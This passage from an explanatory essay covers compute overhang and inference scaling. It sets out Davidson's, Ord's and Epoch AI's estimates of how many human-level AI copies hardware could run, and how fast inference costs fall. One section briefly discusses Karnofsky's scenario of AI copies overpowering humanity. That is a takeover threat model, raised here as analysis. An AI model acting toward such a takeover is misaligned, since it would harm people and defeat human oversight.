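When he added the trade to his takeoff simulation, full automation came about five years earlier. That figure now looks too large. In his simplest calculation, effective compute grew by about half an order of magnitude a year, so one to three orders of magnitude amounted to two to six years of growth. In a later rerun of his model with Epoch AI's data, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, which shortens that to one to three years.

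The saving also depends on the size of the initial surplus. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson noted that the trade brings human-level AI forward by less if its training requirement is lower. If the requirement is 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, then under Chinchilla scaling the cluster that trains the model can afterwards run about 4.2 million copies of it at ten tokens a second. A cluster sized for a training run a tenth as large could run 420,000 copies of the full model, and on the harsher exchange it would do the work of 4,200 people. A cluster sized for a run a hundredth as large would do the work of about four. The developer can therefore cut perhaps one order of magnitude from the training run, which is about a year of growth at recent rates.

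Davidson had good reason to expect better exchange rates by the time they mattered. He expected that if nobody could train human-level AI by about 2035, there would be enough compute to run hundreds of millions of copies of the best systems available. Developers with that much hardware would look hard for new ways to use it. In his talk at Anthropic, he added that better ways of using a finished model, such as improved prompts or access to tools, often help as much as a fivefold increase in training compute, and sometimes more than a twentyfold increase. Researchers can find many of these improvements without large experiments, so progress would be limited more by ideas than by compute.

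### A smaller population, and then a steep climb

If developers use the surplus this way, the first human-level system arrives without the enormous workforce that the copy counts imply. In Davidson's scenario, the number of copies at arrival falls from 10 trillion to between 10,000 and 10 million if developers go all the way down to 10³³ FLOP. Progress toward human-level AI is also more gradual, because AI can do a job at great expense before it can do it cheaply.

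The expense matters because Davidson counted a task as automatable only when there was enough hardware to replace everyone who did it. In his full *Takeoff speeds report*, he expected this condition to make little difference because running a brain's worth of compute was already cheap. An Nvidia A100 did about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and rented for about $1 an hour, so the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that Carlsmith thought was probably enough to match a brain would cost about $10 an hour. But a weaker model that needed 100 times as much compute to do the same work would cost $1,000 an hour, which hardly any employer would pay for ordinary work. In a footnote, Davidson accepted that the first AI able to do a valuable task might be very expensive to run, and that the date when automation became profitable would then be more meaningful.

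Human-level work might still become abundant soon, though. Read from the bottom up, the table shows the workforce growing 100-fold or 1,000-fold with every tenfold increase in the training run, which would take about a year if effective compute keeps growing about tenfold a year. Using up the surplus adds a period in which human-level work is possible but scarce. It doesn't delay the day when a cluster can run 10 trillion copies, which still comes with the run of 10³⁶ FLOP. At recent growth rates, people would get one to three years of warning, and the number of copies would then still grow extremely fast. The early copies might shorten that warning if they work on AI research.

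Takeoff here runs from AI that could do a fifth of cognitive work to AI that could do all of it. If extra thinking helped equally with every task, both ends would move earlier by the same amount. Takeoff gets longer only if extra thinking helps more with the tasks AI automates first than with those it automates last. That is likely, since tasks with easily checked answers are both easier to automate and better suited to repeated attempts. However, in Davidson's tests of which inputs most affected takeoff speed, the limit on trading runtime compute for training compute ranked only seventh.

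Villalobos and Atkinson expected companies to offer cheap-to-run models to the public and keep versions that use far more runtime compute for themselves or a few customers. A company could use those versions to speed up its own AI research, so the gradual phase, when human-level work is possible but expensive, might take place mostly inside a few laboratories, out of public view.

### Why companies also do the reverse

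A company with many users has a commercial reason to trade in the opposite direction, because it saves money by spending more on training to make each copy cheaper to run. Villalobos and Atkinson imagined a model with 300 million users, each making one request of 1,000 tokens a day, which would generate about 110 trillion tokens a year. Training a model the size of GPT-3 by Chinchilla's rule takes 3.5 trillion tokens. Each of these takes about three times as much arithmetic as a generated token, so training uses about a tenth as much compute as a year of serving those users.

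One way to cut runtime compute is to train a smaller model on more text than Chinchilla's rule recommends. They estimate that this can cut runtime compute about fivefold, using about 16 times as much training compute. Another way is pruning, which removes the least important parameters and then trains the model again. At the largest scale in their data, pruning cut runtime compute tenfold for about five times the training compute, though they thought this unusually good trade-off might be due to overfitting, where the model partly memorizes its training examples.

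Each of these methods enlarges the overhang, because the training cluster gets bigger while each copy needs less of it, so the surplus is unlikely to vanish. A company can handle hundreds of millions of ordinary requests with a model that needs little compute and still run a stronger one for hours on a few valuable problems. Customers' willingness to pay determines which use takes up more of its hardware, and competition for ordinary users favours copies that need little compute.

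### Tasks where more thinking stops helping

The exchange also fails for some kinds of work. Epoch AI compared reasoning models with ordinary ones across its collection of benchmarks and found essentially no improvement on about a tenth of them. Reasoning models did much better at competition maths but barely better at writing fiction or guessing where a photograph was taken. OpenAI reportedly found that an early version of o1 brought little improvement in personal writing and editing.

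Epoch AI's tentative explanation is that developers can train models more effectively on maths because the answers are easy to check. But on a test of creative, open-ended answers, several reasoning models outscored GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model known for good writing that had probably used more training compute. Still, the share of real work that gains nothing is probably higher than a tenth, because people who build benchmarks prefer questions with definite answers, a bias Epoch AI acknowledged.

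Thinking for longer also can't usually give a model a fact it never learned, though the model may be able to look it up. Villalobos and Atkinson excluded tasks that depend on specific facts or very particular skills, such as knowing which words rhyme.

Time can also be a limit. A hundred attempts can run in parallel and finish as quickly as one, but a chain of reasoning 100 times longer has to run sequentially, so at the same speed a day's work would take more than three months.

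Most professional work also resembles the programming test limited to ten submissions, or a stricter version of it. A surgeon or a lawyer usually gets one attempt, so generating many answers helps only if the system can tell which is best. In that setting, Villalobos and Atkinson found that runtime compute could replace at most about one order of magnitude of training compute.

These limits matter more for full automation than for partial automation. Davidson's example applies one exchange rate between runtime and training compute to all cognitive work. If runtime compute could replace 99% of the training compute on four-fifths of tasks and none of it on the rest, developers would automate most work much earlier, but they would still need the full-sized training run to automate everything. The early automation could make that run happen sooner by speeding up research, but this effect is weaker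 than the one in his example.

Research on AI software falls somewhere in between. A system can test whether its code runs and whether a small experiment improves a score, and it can make thousands of attempts at both. It is much harder to check whether a line of research is worth a year of a laboratory's compute. Villalobos and Atkinson thought few economically important tasks would be easy to check, but they named hacking and chip design as possible examples. A developer with a lot of spare runtime compute might therefore have systems that match human specialists at those tasks well before they can do most other jobs.

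## The argument that heavy inference makes the first human-level systems few and expensive

A developer might choose to use up its spare runtime compute, as Davidson expected, or it might have to. If training larger models stops making them much better, developers have to look for further gains in longer thinking, which costs money every time the model does a job. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, concluded that the first human-level systems might therefore be few in number and might even cost more than the people they match.

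### From bigger training runs to longer thinking

Until about 2024, developers improved language models mainly by scaling up pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pre-training compute grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024. Then unnamed employees of leading laboratories told reporters that models much larger than GPT-4 were only modestly better, possibly because good training text was running out. OpenAI had just announced o1, which scored higher in a hard maths competition when it used more compute for each answer.

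On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ord explained the difference between pre-training and inference by comparing a model to an employee. Pre-training is like the employee's schooling, which is expensive but helps with every later task. Inference is like the time the employee spends on one report. A client who wants ten times as much thought has to pay for ten times as many hours, and pay again for the next report.

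The premise that pre-training has stalled is the least certain part of the argument. Ord relied on the anonymous reports and on the muted launch of GPT-4.5, which had used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4. He said that performance is hard to measure and that some people found GPT-4.5 impressive. Even if pre-training hasn't stalled, the argument applies to whatever part of a model's ability comes from extra inference.

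The effect of extra inference on the overhang also depends on when developers use it. Using it at deployment makes each job more expensive, which shrinks the overhang. Using it during training has nearly the opposite effect, because it produces data that makes the next model better.

### What a hundredfold increase does to the number of copies

Amodei expected a training cluster to be able to run millions of copies of the finished model. Ord pointed out that if each job takes 100 times as much inference, the same chips can do only 1% as many jobs at once. A cluster that could run 420,000 copies of a GPT-4-sized model at ten tokens a second would then do the work of 4,200 copies.

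That 1% compares a model with itself, before and after the extra thinking. The real alternative is a larger model, which also costs more to run. In the Forethought essay, Ord offered a rule of thumb for comparing them:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

By this rule, a hundredfold increase in inference is worth about a 25-fold increase in training compute. Under Chinchilla scaling, a model trained with 25 times the compute has five times the parameters, so each token takes five times as much compute. On the same chips, the smaller model thinking 100 times longer would therefore do about 5% as many jobs as the larger one. But the larger model's developer needs a cluster 25 times as big, which can afterwards run about 2.1 million copies. The smaller cluster can run 4,200 copies of the smaller model, or 0.2% as many.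 Ord's figure lies between 0.2% and 5%, and on any of these comparisons heavy inference makes the population much smaller.

Heavy inference also raises the cost of running each copy. Ord thought earlier trends implied that the first human-level systems would cost much less than human labour. Their owners could then deploy them at a large profit and use the money to rent chips for more copies, which would earn more profit. But each tenfold increase in inference at deployment could raise the running cost by up to tenfold. If that cost exceeded the human wage, this cycle of profit and expansion wouldn't start.

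Ord said on the podcast that each step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much compute. In his example, a model has to reach the level of a hypothetical GPT-6, two steps beyond GPT-4, before it transforms the economy. If developers get both steps from inference, every use costs 10,000 times as much, so a system that might have cost $1 an hour costs $10,000. Companies would rush to move jobs onto the system at $1 an hour, but at $10,000 hardly anything would happen at first.

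He assumed that each tenfold increase in pre-training that developers replace with inference makes every use ten times as expensive. His rule of thumb gives a factor of about 8.5, because replacing a tenfold increase takes about 27 times as much inference, but the larger model would have cost about three times as much per token.

Ord saw an advantage in the expense. Safety researchers could study a system for years before it was cheap enough to change society, and world leaders could see it for themselves. A superintelligent system that cost $1 million an hour would be useless for ordinary work, but he thought a six-hour demonstration to the United Nations General Assembly could be worth the $6 million.

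Heavy inference also makes stolen parameters less useful. A thief avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for inference, so fewer outsiders could run many copies on their own chips. However, inference can be spread over many data centres, while training needs its chips close together, so more of the world's hardware is suitable for inference.

### How Ord revised the argument

Eight months later, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in London, published a revised version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord 2025). Ord kept the claims that inference at deployment would reduce the number of copies of the first human-level systems and raise their cost, but softened most of the others. He now wrote that stolen and openly released parameters would lose only "somewhat" in value, because a criminal who wants a few very good answers, for example about chemical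 weapons, could afford to run a modest model for a long time on each.

He also dropped the 0.7 rule of thumb and kept only the range from his first version, in which ten times as much inference might be worth three to ten times as much pre-training. He noted that the gains often stop after a few orders of magnitude, which limits how expensive the first human-level systems can be to run. If extra thinking stops helping after a thousandfold increase, developers can't reach human level by running a model at 10,000 times its usual cost, and they have to train a better model first.

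Ord suggested in a footnote that it might be better to think of the copies as slower instead of fewer. Amodei's copies worked at 10 to 100 times human speed, so copies that had to think 100 times as long would work at between a tenth of human speed and about human speed. The total work done per day falls by the same factor either way, but slow copies may be worse than few copies for research, because many steps have to wait for earlier ones.

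Ord also cited xAI's Grok 4 as inconclusive support for the assumption that most new ability would come from inference at deployment. xAI reportedly used about as much compute on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, as on pre-training, but the model's performance didn't seem to improve much.

### Karnofsky's population at o3's prices

*Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, a forum post from soon after OpenAI announced its o3 model, applies the same reasoning to Karnofsky's scenario, in which several hundred million copies of the first human-level system overpower humanity. At its most expensive setting, o3 cost about $3,000 per puzzle on ARC-AGI, a test of visual reasoning. The post concludes that the scenario is much less plausible if the first human-level systems are that expensive. It also concludes that the overhang will probably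 be smaller, because frontier models will cost about 1,000 times more to deploy than people expected.

If 300 million copies each did one $3,000 task, the total cost would be $900 billion, almost 1% of the world's annual output. The post treats this as a reason to worry less about a large or fast population of AI systems and slightly more about a few systems that are much smarter than people.

The price of those puzzles is a poor guide to the cost of professional work, though, because ARC-AGI consists of problems that people find easy and models find hard. Ord told 80,000 Hours that his ten-year-old could solve one in a couple of minutes, that hiring someone online to do it would probably cost less than $5, and that o3 had written as much text as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to solve one. The comparison would be very different for tasks where people are slow and expensive, such as competition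 programming, where o3 already performed at the level of the best 200 people in the world. The post also estimates that inference costs are falling about tenfold a year. At that rate, a $3,000 puzzle would cost $3 three years later, which is less than the human price.

### When the thinking goes into training

The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that the post had missed the main use of such models, which he thinks is to produce training data for their successors. When o1 reaches the right answer to a problem, the laboratory can cut out the dead ends and train the next model on the clean solution. If running a model costs 1,000 times more than expected, the laboratory has a reason to keep it private and use its output to train better models that cost 100 times more than expected, then ten times more, and eventually no more than expected.

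A few weeks later, Ord described the same process under the name iterated distillation and amplification. His example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind trained to play the board game Go. It worked like this:

- DeepMind started with a network that suggested moves and estimated who was winning.
- It amplified the network with a search that called it thousands of times per move, and had this stronger player play 25,000 games against itself.
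- It then trained the network to predict the stronger player's choices without the search, a step that Ord called distillation.
- It repeated the cycle with the improved network.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero had passed the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol, and within 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to none. After 40 days and 29 million games, it had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. Training had also distilled years of search into its network. Choosing each move from a single evaluation of the board, without search, the network still scored 3,055, about the level of a professional.

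The overhang would return if this worked for language models. DeepMind needed the compute for all those games only once, and the network took very little compute to run afterwards. Compute that a laboratory uses to generate data likewise adds to training compute without making the finished model larger. If a developer uses nine times as much compute to generate data as to pre-train a GPT-4-sized model, and still finishes in four months, its cluster has to be ten times as fast and can afterwards run 4.2 million copies instead of 420,000.

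In the GovAI version, Ord was cautious about whether this would happen, because the process might stop improving early, need a larger network each round, or work only in maths and programming. No laboratory was known to have used the full cycle successfully on a language model by October 2025, which he thought was another reason for caution. Several people who replied to Gwern asked where the feedback would come from, since most work doesn't produce a winner as Go does. Another commenter thought each new model would be larger as well as better. In that case each copy would need more compute to run, and the number of copies would grow more slowly than training compute.

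Inference during training would also hide the change. The EU's AI Act counts this compute towards its threshold for closer oversight, but the duties apply only when a company puts the model on the European market. A laboratory could therefore go through many rounds of such training without outsiders knowing. Ord expected a more abrupt shock when the laboratory released a cheap, capable model and had a large cluster ready to run it.

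### How fast the cost of a given ability falls

Ord described the price of the first human-level systems falling gradually from $10,000 an hour to $5,000, $2,000 and $1,000, with new customers at each price. The disagreement is mostly about how long that would take.

The most thorough measurement before 2026 comes from Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*. They recovered old price lists from the Internet Archive, covering April 2024 to November 2025, and multiplied each model's token prices by the number of tokens it had used on a benchmark. That gave the cost of running the whole test. They then fitted this equation:

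log(cost of the test) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

The logit function stretches scores near 0% and 100%, where each extra point is harder to gain. β₂ measures how fast the cost of achieving a fixed score falls. The analysis focuses on models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, because a sensible customer wouldn't buy the others.

The cost fell about 5.3-fold a year for PhD-level science questions (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7-fold for competition maths (5.3 to 25.9). For software engineering, the estimate was 4.7-fold, but it came from only 13 data points and its interval runs from 0.7 to 32. A factor below one means the cost rose, so the software engineering result is consistent with no fall at all. Including models that offered worse value lowered the three rates to 3.8, 7.0 and 1.6. Costs fell fastest for abilities close to the frontier. On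 the science questions, the cost fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

Gundlach and colleagues also separated the effect of better methods from that of cheaper hardware. Anyone can run an open-weight model because its developer has published the parameters, so competition should keep its price near the cost of the chips. Prices for these models fell about 4.6-fold a year on both the science and the maths tests. After dividing by the improvement in hardware, they attributed roughly a threefold annual gain to better methods. A developer with a fixed cluster gets only that gain, because it doesn't benefit from cheaper chips until it buys them.

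At the same time, the cost of running the best model available rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Both trends can hold at once. If inference becomes ten times cheaper but beating the record takes 100 times as much of it, the new record costs ten times as much as the last one. The first human-level system will probably set a record, so the rising trend is the better guide to its initial running cost, and the falling trend to its cost afterwards.

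Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) responded directly to Ord by citing the downward trend in inference costs. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 got the same score with about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, but the total cost still fell about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. Epoch AI put the general trend at five- to tenfold a year. At the tenfold rate, a complex piece of software that first cost $50,000 to reproduce would cost $500 two years later.

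Epoch AI gave several reasons for the fall. Developers can train a small model to imitate a large one's reasoning, engineers keep reducing the computation needed to produce each token, and newer models often reach the same answer in fewer steps. Epoch AI also acknowledged that the fall might slow, because a model may need some minimum size to work well on its own, and small models that imitate large ones are often more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest.

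David Roodman and Lynette Bye later gave a higher estimate, writing for Epoch AI in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. Their figure is based on work by Emberson and Roodman, who looked for the cheapest way to reach each level of performance with any model, reasoning setting or token budget.

### Why the price per token and the price per task disagree

A customer who wants a job done pays for tokens, so the cost has two parts:

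cost per task = tokens per task × price per token

The price per token and the number of tokens per answer can change independently. Token prices fell quickly at first. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Then reasoning models started using far more tokens for each answer, so an answer could be expensive even when the price per token was low. The reverse happened in the FrontierMath example, where GPT-5.2's tokens were nearly three times as expensive but it used far fewer of them.

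The most careful study of token prices, Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), found a much slower fall than the studies of whole tasks. Zhu collected 21,024 posted prices, built a scale of ability from 4,605 benchmark scores, and estimated how the price of a token changed from month to month for models of equal ability. That price fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026 (95% interval 10% to 59%). All of the fall came from better models entering the market at similar prices, because the price of any one model hardly changed. Half of the fall occurred in February and September 2025, and there was no measurable fall from January to July 2026.

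The two estimates differ partly because Zhu averages over the whole market, including expensive models, while Gundlach and colleagues follow the best value at each level. But even the cheapest listing among Zhu's more capable models fell in price by only about 37% to 57% a year per token, far less than the 80% to 90% implied by a five- to tenfold fall per task. If both studies are right, most of the recent savings have come from models needing fewer tokens for the same job.

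Zhu tried to test this but couldn't. He reported a result for the price per completed task in an earlier version of his study, then withdrew it in the revision. His token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which he had to apply to every earlier month, so the data couldn't show models using fewer tokens over time. The counts also covered only 14 of the 87 models that define Epoch AI's lowest-cost line. All 12 of his estimates were consistent with either a rise or a fall. His study gives no evidence against the 13-fold figure, but it is a good reason not to infer the cost of work from the price of tokens.

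The way people set up a model also changes its cost. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) tested models on data analysis and priced them at the rates their providers charged on 6 October 2026. An ordinary run cost $8.46 per task with GPT-6 Astra and about 5.5 cents with GLM, a Chinese model. In the same tests, orchestration, in which several model instances share the work, multiplied the cost per task by between 1.7 and 4 depending on the group of models, although the price of a token stayed the same.

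Prices also differ from running costs. According to Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026), companies were spending more on AI in total even as tokens became cheaper, and competition had pushed laboratories to price aggressively. OpenAI expected to burn $14 billion in 2026. If a laboratory sells below cost, its prices understate the compute each task uses, and the number of copies that can run depends on that compute.

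### Cost compared with a person's wage

A system that uses 100 times more inference may still cost less than a person if it was cheap enough to start with. Most of the evidence uses tests by METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks models can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, estimated that frontier models do tasks at their 50% time horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share hasn't grown as models have improved. On this view, total costs have risen because the tasks are longer. A model that does a day's work can cost more than one that does an hour's work and still cost the same share of the human price. Starting from 3%, developers could increase inference about 33-fold before reaching the human price, and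 a hundredfold increase would bring the cost to three times that price.

Ord later used the same kind of tests to calculate that GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks that take people 45 minutes, but about $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half, the limit of its ability. That was more than a person would cost, even though o3 failed half the time. These estimates are far above Redwood Research's figure, probably in part because Ord priced each model at the top of its range, where a lot of extra thinking gains very little. Epoch AI objected that all the models he compared were the best available when they came out, so his comparison leaves out how much cheaper the same ability became later.

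Failed attempts also raise the cost. If an agent succeeds half the time and someone can check each result cheaply, it needs two attempts on average, so 3% of the human cost becomes 6%. If checking takes as long as doing the work, most of the saving disappears.

### A hundredfold cost that falls tenfold a year

Suppose a developer trains its first human-level system with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP and could have run 4.2 million copies at $1 an hour each. But the system turns out to need 100 times as much inference, so the developer can afford only 42,000 copies at $100 an hour each. After that, the cost of the same work falls tenfold a year while the budget stays the same.

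| Time since the first system | Cost per human-equivalent hour | Human-equivalent copies |
|---|---|---|
| At first | $100 | 42,000 |
| 6 months | $32 | 130,000 |
| 1 year | $10 | 420,000 |
| 2 years | $1 | 4.2 million |
| 3 years | 10 cents | 42 million |

The large population arrives two years late, and the number of copies doubles about every three and a half months during the delay. If a professional costs $50 an hour, the system becomes cheaper than a person in less than four months, so it loses money on ordinary work for only a small part of those two years. Even the first 42,000 copies would about double the workforce Davidson counted on software for the most advanced AI, if the developer was willing to pay for them.

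Other rates of decline change the result a lot:

| Yearly fall in cost | Time until the hundredfold increase is gone | Population doubles every |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | 1.8 years | 3 months |
| 10-fold | 2 years | 4 months |
| 5-fold | 2.9 years | 5 months |
| 3-fold, from better methods alone | 4.2 years | 8 months |
| 1.7-fold, the average fall in token prices | 9 years | 16 months |

Most of the evidence about whole tasks shows prices falling between threefold and 13-fold a year, which gives a delay of two to four years. The last row applies only if the number of tokens needed for the same work stops falling. Prices would also fall unevenly, since Zhu found that they drop mainly when new models appear. The number of copies could stay small for months and then grow several-fold in a week.

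When the interviewer at 80,000 Hours made a similar calculation, Ord replied that the cost reductions won't continue forever. Nobody knows where the floor is, and the cost could get stuck while the system is still too expensive for almost all work. Lowering it further would then take a new breakthrough. The interviewer answered that there is probably a lot of room left, because brains use far less energy than current models. Ord agreed, but thought that reductions that large might take a new kind of system.

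Ord later argued that more reinforcement learning wouldn't solve the problem either. He compared two charts from OpenAI's announcement of o1, in which a hundredfold increase in inference raised the model's maths score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from inference would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. He also thought reinforcement learning helps mostly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, so its benefits still require more inference on every task.

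Epoch AI accepted that more inference is often the cheaper way to solve a task, but gave little weight to the 10,000 figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, so Ord had to estimate the slopes from a few points. Better training methods can also double the slope, at least in small experiments. The exact figure is therefore doubtful, but his broader point, that every job has its own inference cost, doesn't depend on it.

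Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that as costs fall, a developer could give each copy more thinking instead of running more copies. In the example, the developer can run 4.2 million human-level copies after two years. It could instead run 42,000 copies that each do 100 times as much thinking, and these would be considerably better than human experts if extra thinking still helps. In earlier forecasts, a large human-level workforce came before superhuman systems. With heavy inference, abundant human-level labour might arrive at the same time as a small, expensive supply of superhuman labour.

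Greenblatt also roughly estimated that the early population would be 20,000 human equivalents. He assumed that in about three years a developer would have compute worth $15 million an hour, that the first expert-level AI would cost ten times as much as a $300-an-hour expert, and that each copy would work four times as many hours as a human. If efficiency then improved 50-fold a year, there would be a million human equivalents within a year. He thought the scarcity might last only three months or less, because AI systems would already be speeding up research. Someone replied that such a short delay would hardly change the outcome. Greenblatt disagreed, because by the time expert-level work became cheap, the money once needed for the first expert-level AIs might buy AI well beyond that level.

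## How many human-equivalent workers today's hardware can run

Greenblatt's figure of 20,000 human equivalents was based on a guess about the budget a developer might have in about three years. Existing chips are easier to count because their makers report sales. Several people have estimated how many human workers those chips could match, and their estimates differ far more than their chip counts do.

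### How many chips there are

Epoch AI estimates AI chip sales from company earnings, disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports, and converts each type of chip into H100-equivalents. In January 2026, the first version of the count, *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, put the total above 15 million. In May, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gave about 20 million for all sales up to the end of 2025. The count covers chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which in Epoch AI's judgement make up the large majority of the world's AI computing power. It leaves out smaller makers and most older chips, but sales grow so fast that the last two years account for most of the stock.

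About 16 million H100-equivalents were working at the end of 2025 if buyers take three months to install chips, or about 12 million if they take six.

The stock of AI computing power roughly tripled during 2025 and has kept growing. In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, that the computing power added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Buyers added roughly 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025. On that trend, they would add more than 30 million in 2026, and total sales would pass 50 million by the end of the year. About 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

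### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the stock at the end of 2025, up from 63% early in 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and mostly rent it. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent a data centre of about 300,000 H100-equivalents from a competitor, xAI.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimated how much computing power five leading developers were using at the end of 2025. The last column divides each median estimate by the 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably in operation then.

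| Developer | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Share of working stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |

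OpenAI's figure is one of the firmer ones because the company disclosed that its data centres could draw 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are much less certain because their parent companies divide their chips between AI research, cloud customers and the programs that choose posts and advertisements. Together the five used about 38% of the working stock, or about half if chips take six months to install. Cloud customers, smaller developers, recommendation systems and models for images, speech and biology used the rest.

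In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing to serve customers and the other half for research and development, which includes training. In 2024, a larger share went to research and development, and most of that went to experiments rather than final training runs.

The copy-count formula counts only the copies the training cluster could run. The earlier example of a 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP run used 300,000 H100s, about 17% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025, so OpenAI's whole fleet could run almost six times as many copies.

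The biggest developers' share of the world's computing power is also growing. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the total and their share kept rising by a third each year, they would have about 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. Epoch AI offered this as a naive illustration, but it suggests that a single developer's potential workforce could grow faster than the world's for a while.

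### Epoch AI's count of digital workers

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many "human-equivalent digital workers" OpenAI could run. It divided the number of tokens OpenAI's models produce in a day by the number a person processes in a working day.

It estimated the daily tokens in two ways:

- From hardware, OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents at the time and used about 44% of them, or 480,000, to run models. Chips running models usually reach only a fraction of their rated speed, which Epoch AI put at 5% to 30%. That left about 10²⁵ FLOP a day. GPT-5 probably takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, so the chips could produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.
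- From usage, ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, that is 16 trillion tokens, and customers who use the models through OpenAI's programming interface (API) might add a quarter, for 20 trillion in all.

Combining the two gave a median of about 19 trillion. For comparison, Google's models reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or more than 30 trillion a day. The comparison is loose because the count probably includes text the models read as well as text they wrote.

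A person's output is harder to measure, because counting only what people write or say would miss most of their thinking. Epoch AI instead used an estimate that people think at about 380 words a minute. Over eight hours that is 182,000 words, or about 240,000 tokens. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers.

This assumes that a token from GPT-5 is worth as much as a token of human thought. Epoch AI doubted that and tried a second method based on METR's software tasks. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, so matching an eight-hour day takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens. By this method, 19 trillion tokens would match 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined both methods because the number of tokens GPT-5 needs relative to a person varies so much between tasks (it translates text with far fewer, for example).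 The median estimate was 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

The estimate covers only tasks that the models can already do. Nearly every job also includes work that GPT-5 couldn't do however long it ran, so the estimate doesn't mean that OpenAI could have replaced 7 million employees in 2025. The usage method counts tokens that ChatGPT's customers were already requesting, so OpenAI would have had to take most of those workers away from its users. However, chips running at 5% to 30% of their rated speed could produce more if the work were easier to schedule, as a large batch of research tasks might be.

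Seven million human-equivalent workers would be more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer and several hundred times the roughly 10,000 people at the leading AI laboratories, but about two orders of magnitude fewer than the world's working population. On this estimate, if models had been able to do all the work, the hardware of 2025 could have run enough workers to matter a great deal for AI research, but too few to matter much for the whole economy.

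Epoch AI compared its result with the older method of dividing available computing power by what a brain needs. At Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, 10²⁵ FLOP a day would run only about 100,000 brains around the clock. If each worked eight hours a day, the figure would be about 350,000, roughly a twentieth of Epoch's 7 million. The brain may be a poor guide to how much compute a language model needs for software tasks. Or the models may need little compute partly because they can't yet do everything a brain does, in which case the same hardware would run fewer copies of later systems that can.

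### Counting from prices and from continuous work

In *Compute as People*, the anonymous blogger caseymilkweed started from METR's tasks, where work that took people about 13 hours cost about $80 at the models' API prices, or roughly $6 per hour of human work. Amazon's cloud service charged about twice that for an hour on an H100, so caseymilkweed estimated that half an hour on an H100 replaces an hour of expert labour. At that rate, the Nvidia chips that existed at the end of 2024, equivalent to about 4 million H100s, could do the work of 8 million people, or about 1% of the world's billion or so knowledge workers.

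The estimate depends a lot on the rental price. If an H100 cost $3 an hour instead of $12, $6 would buy two hours on it instead of half an hour, and the 8 million would shrink to 2 million. API prices can also differ from the cost of the computing.

*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, a blog post about the situation in early 2026, counts agents that work continuously, meaning models that plan, act and check results without waiting for a person to type. It assumes that each one generates 100 tokens a second. The steps are:

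- The world has AI chips equivalent to about 6 million H200s (the H200 is an H100 with more memory), and 60% of them run models.
- A server with eight of these chips can generate about 3,000 tokens a second, but a commercial service can use only half of that, because it needs spare capacity for busy periods.
- Each server therefore supports 15 agents, and all the servers together support about 6.8 million.

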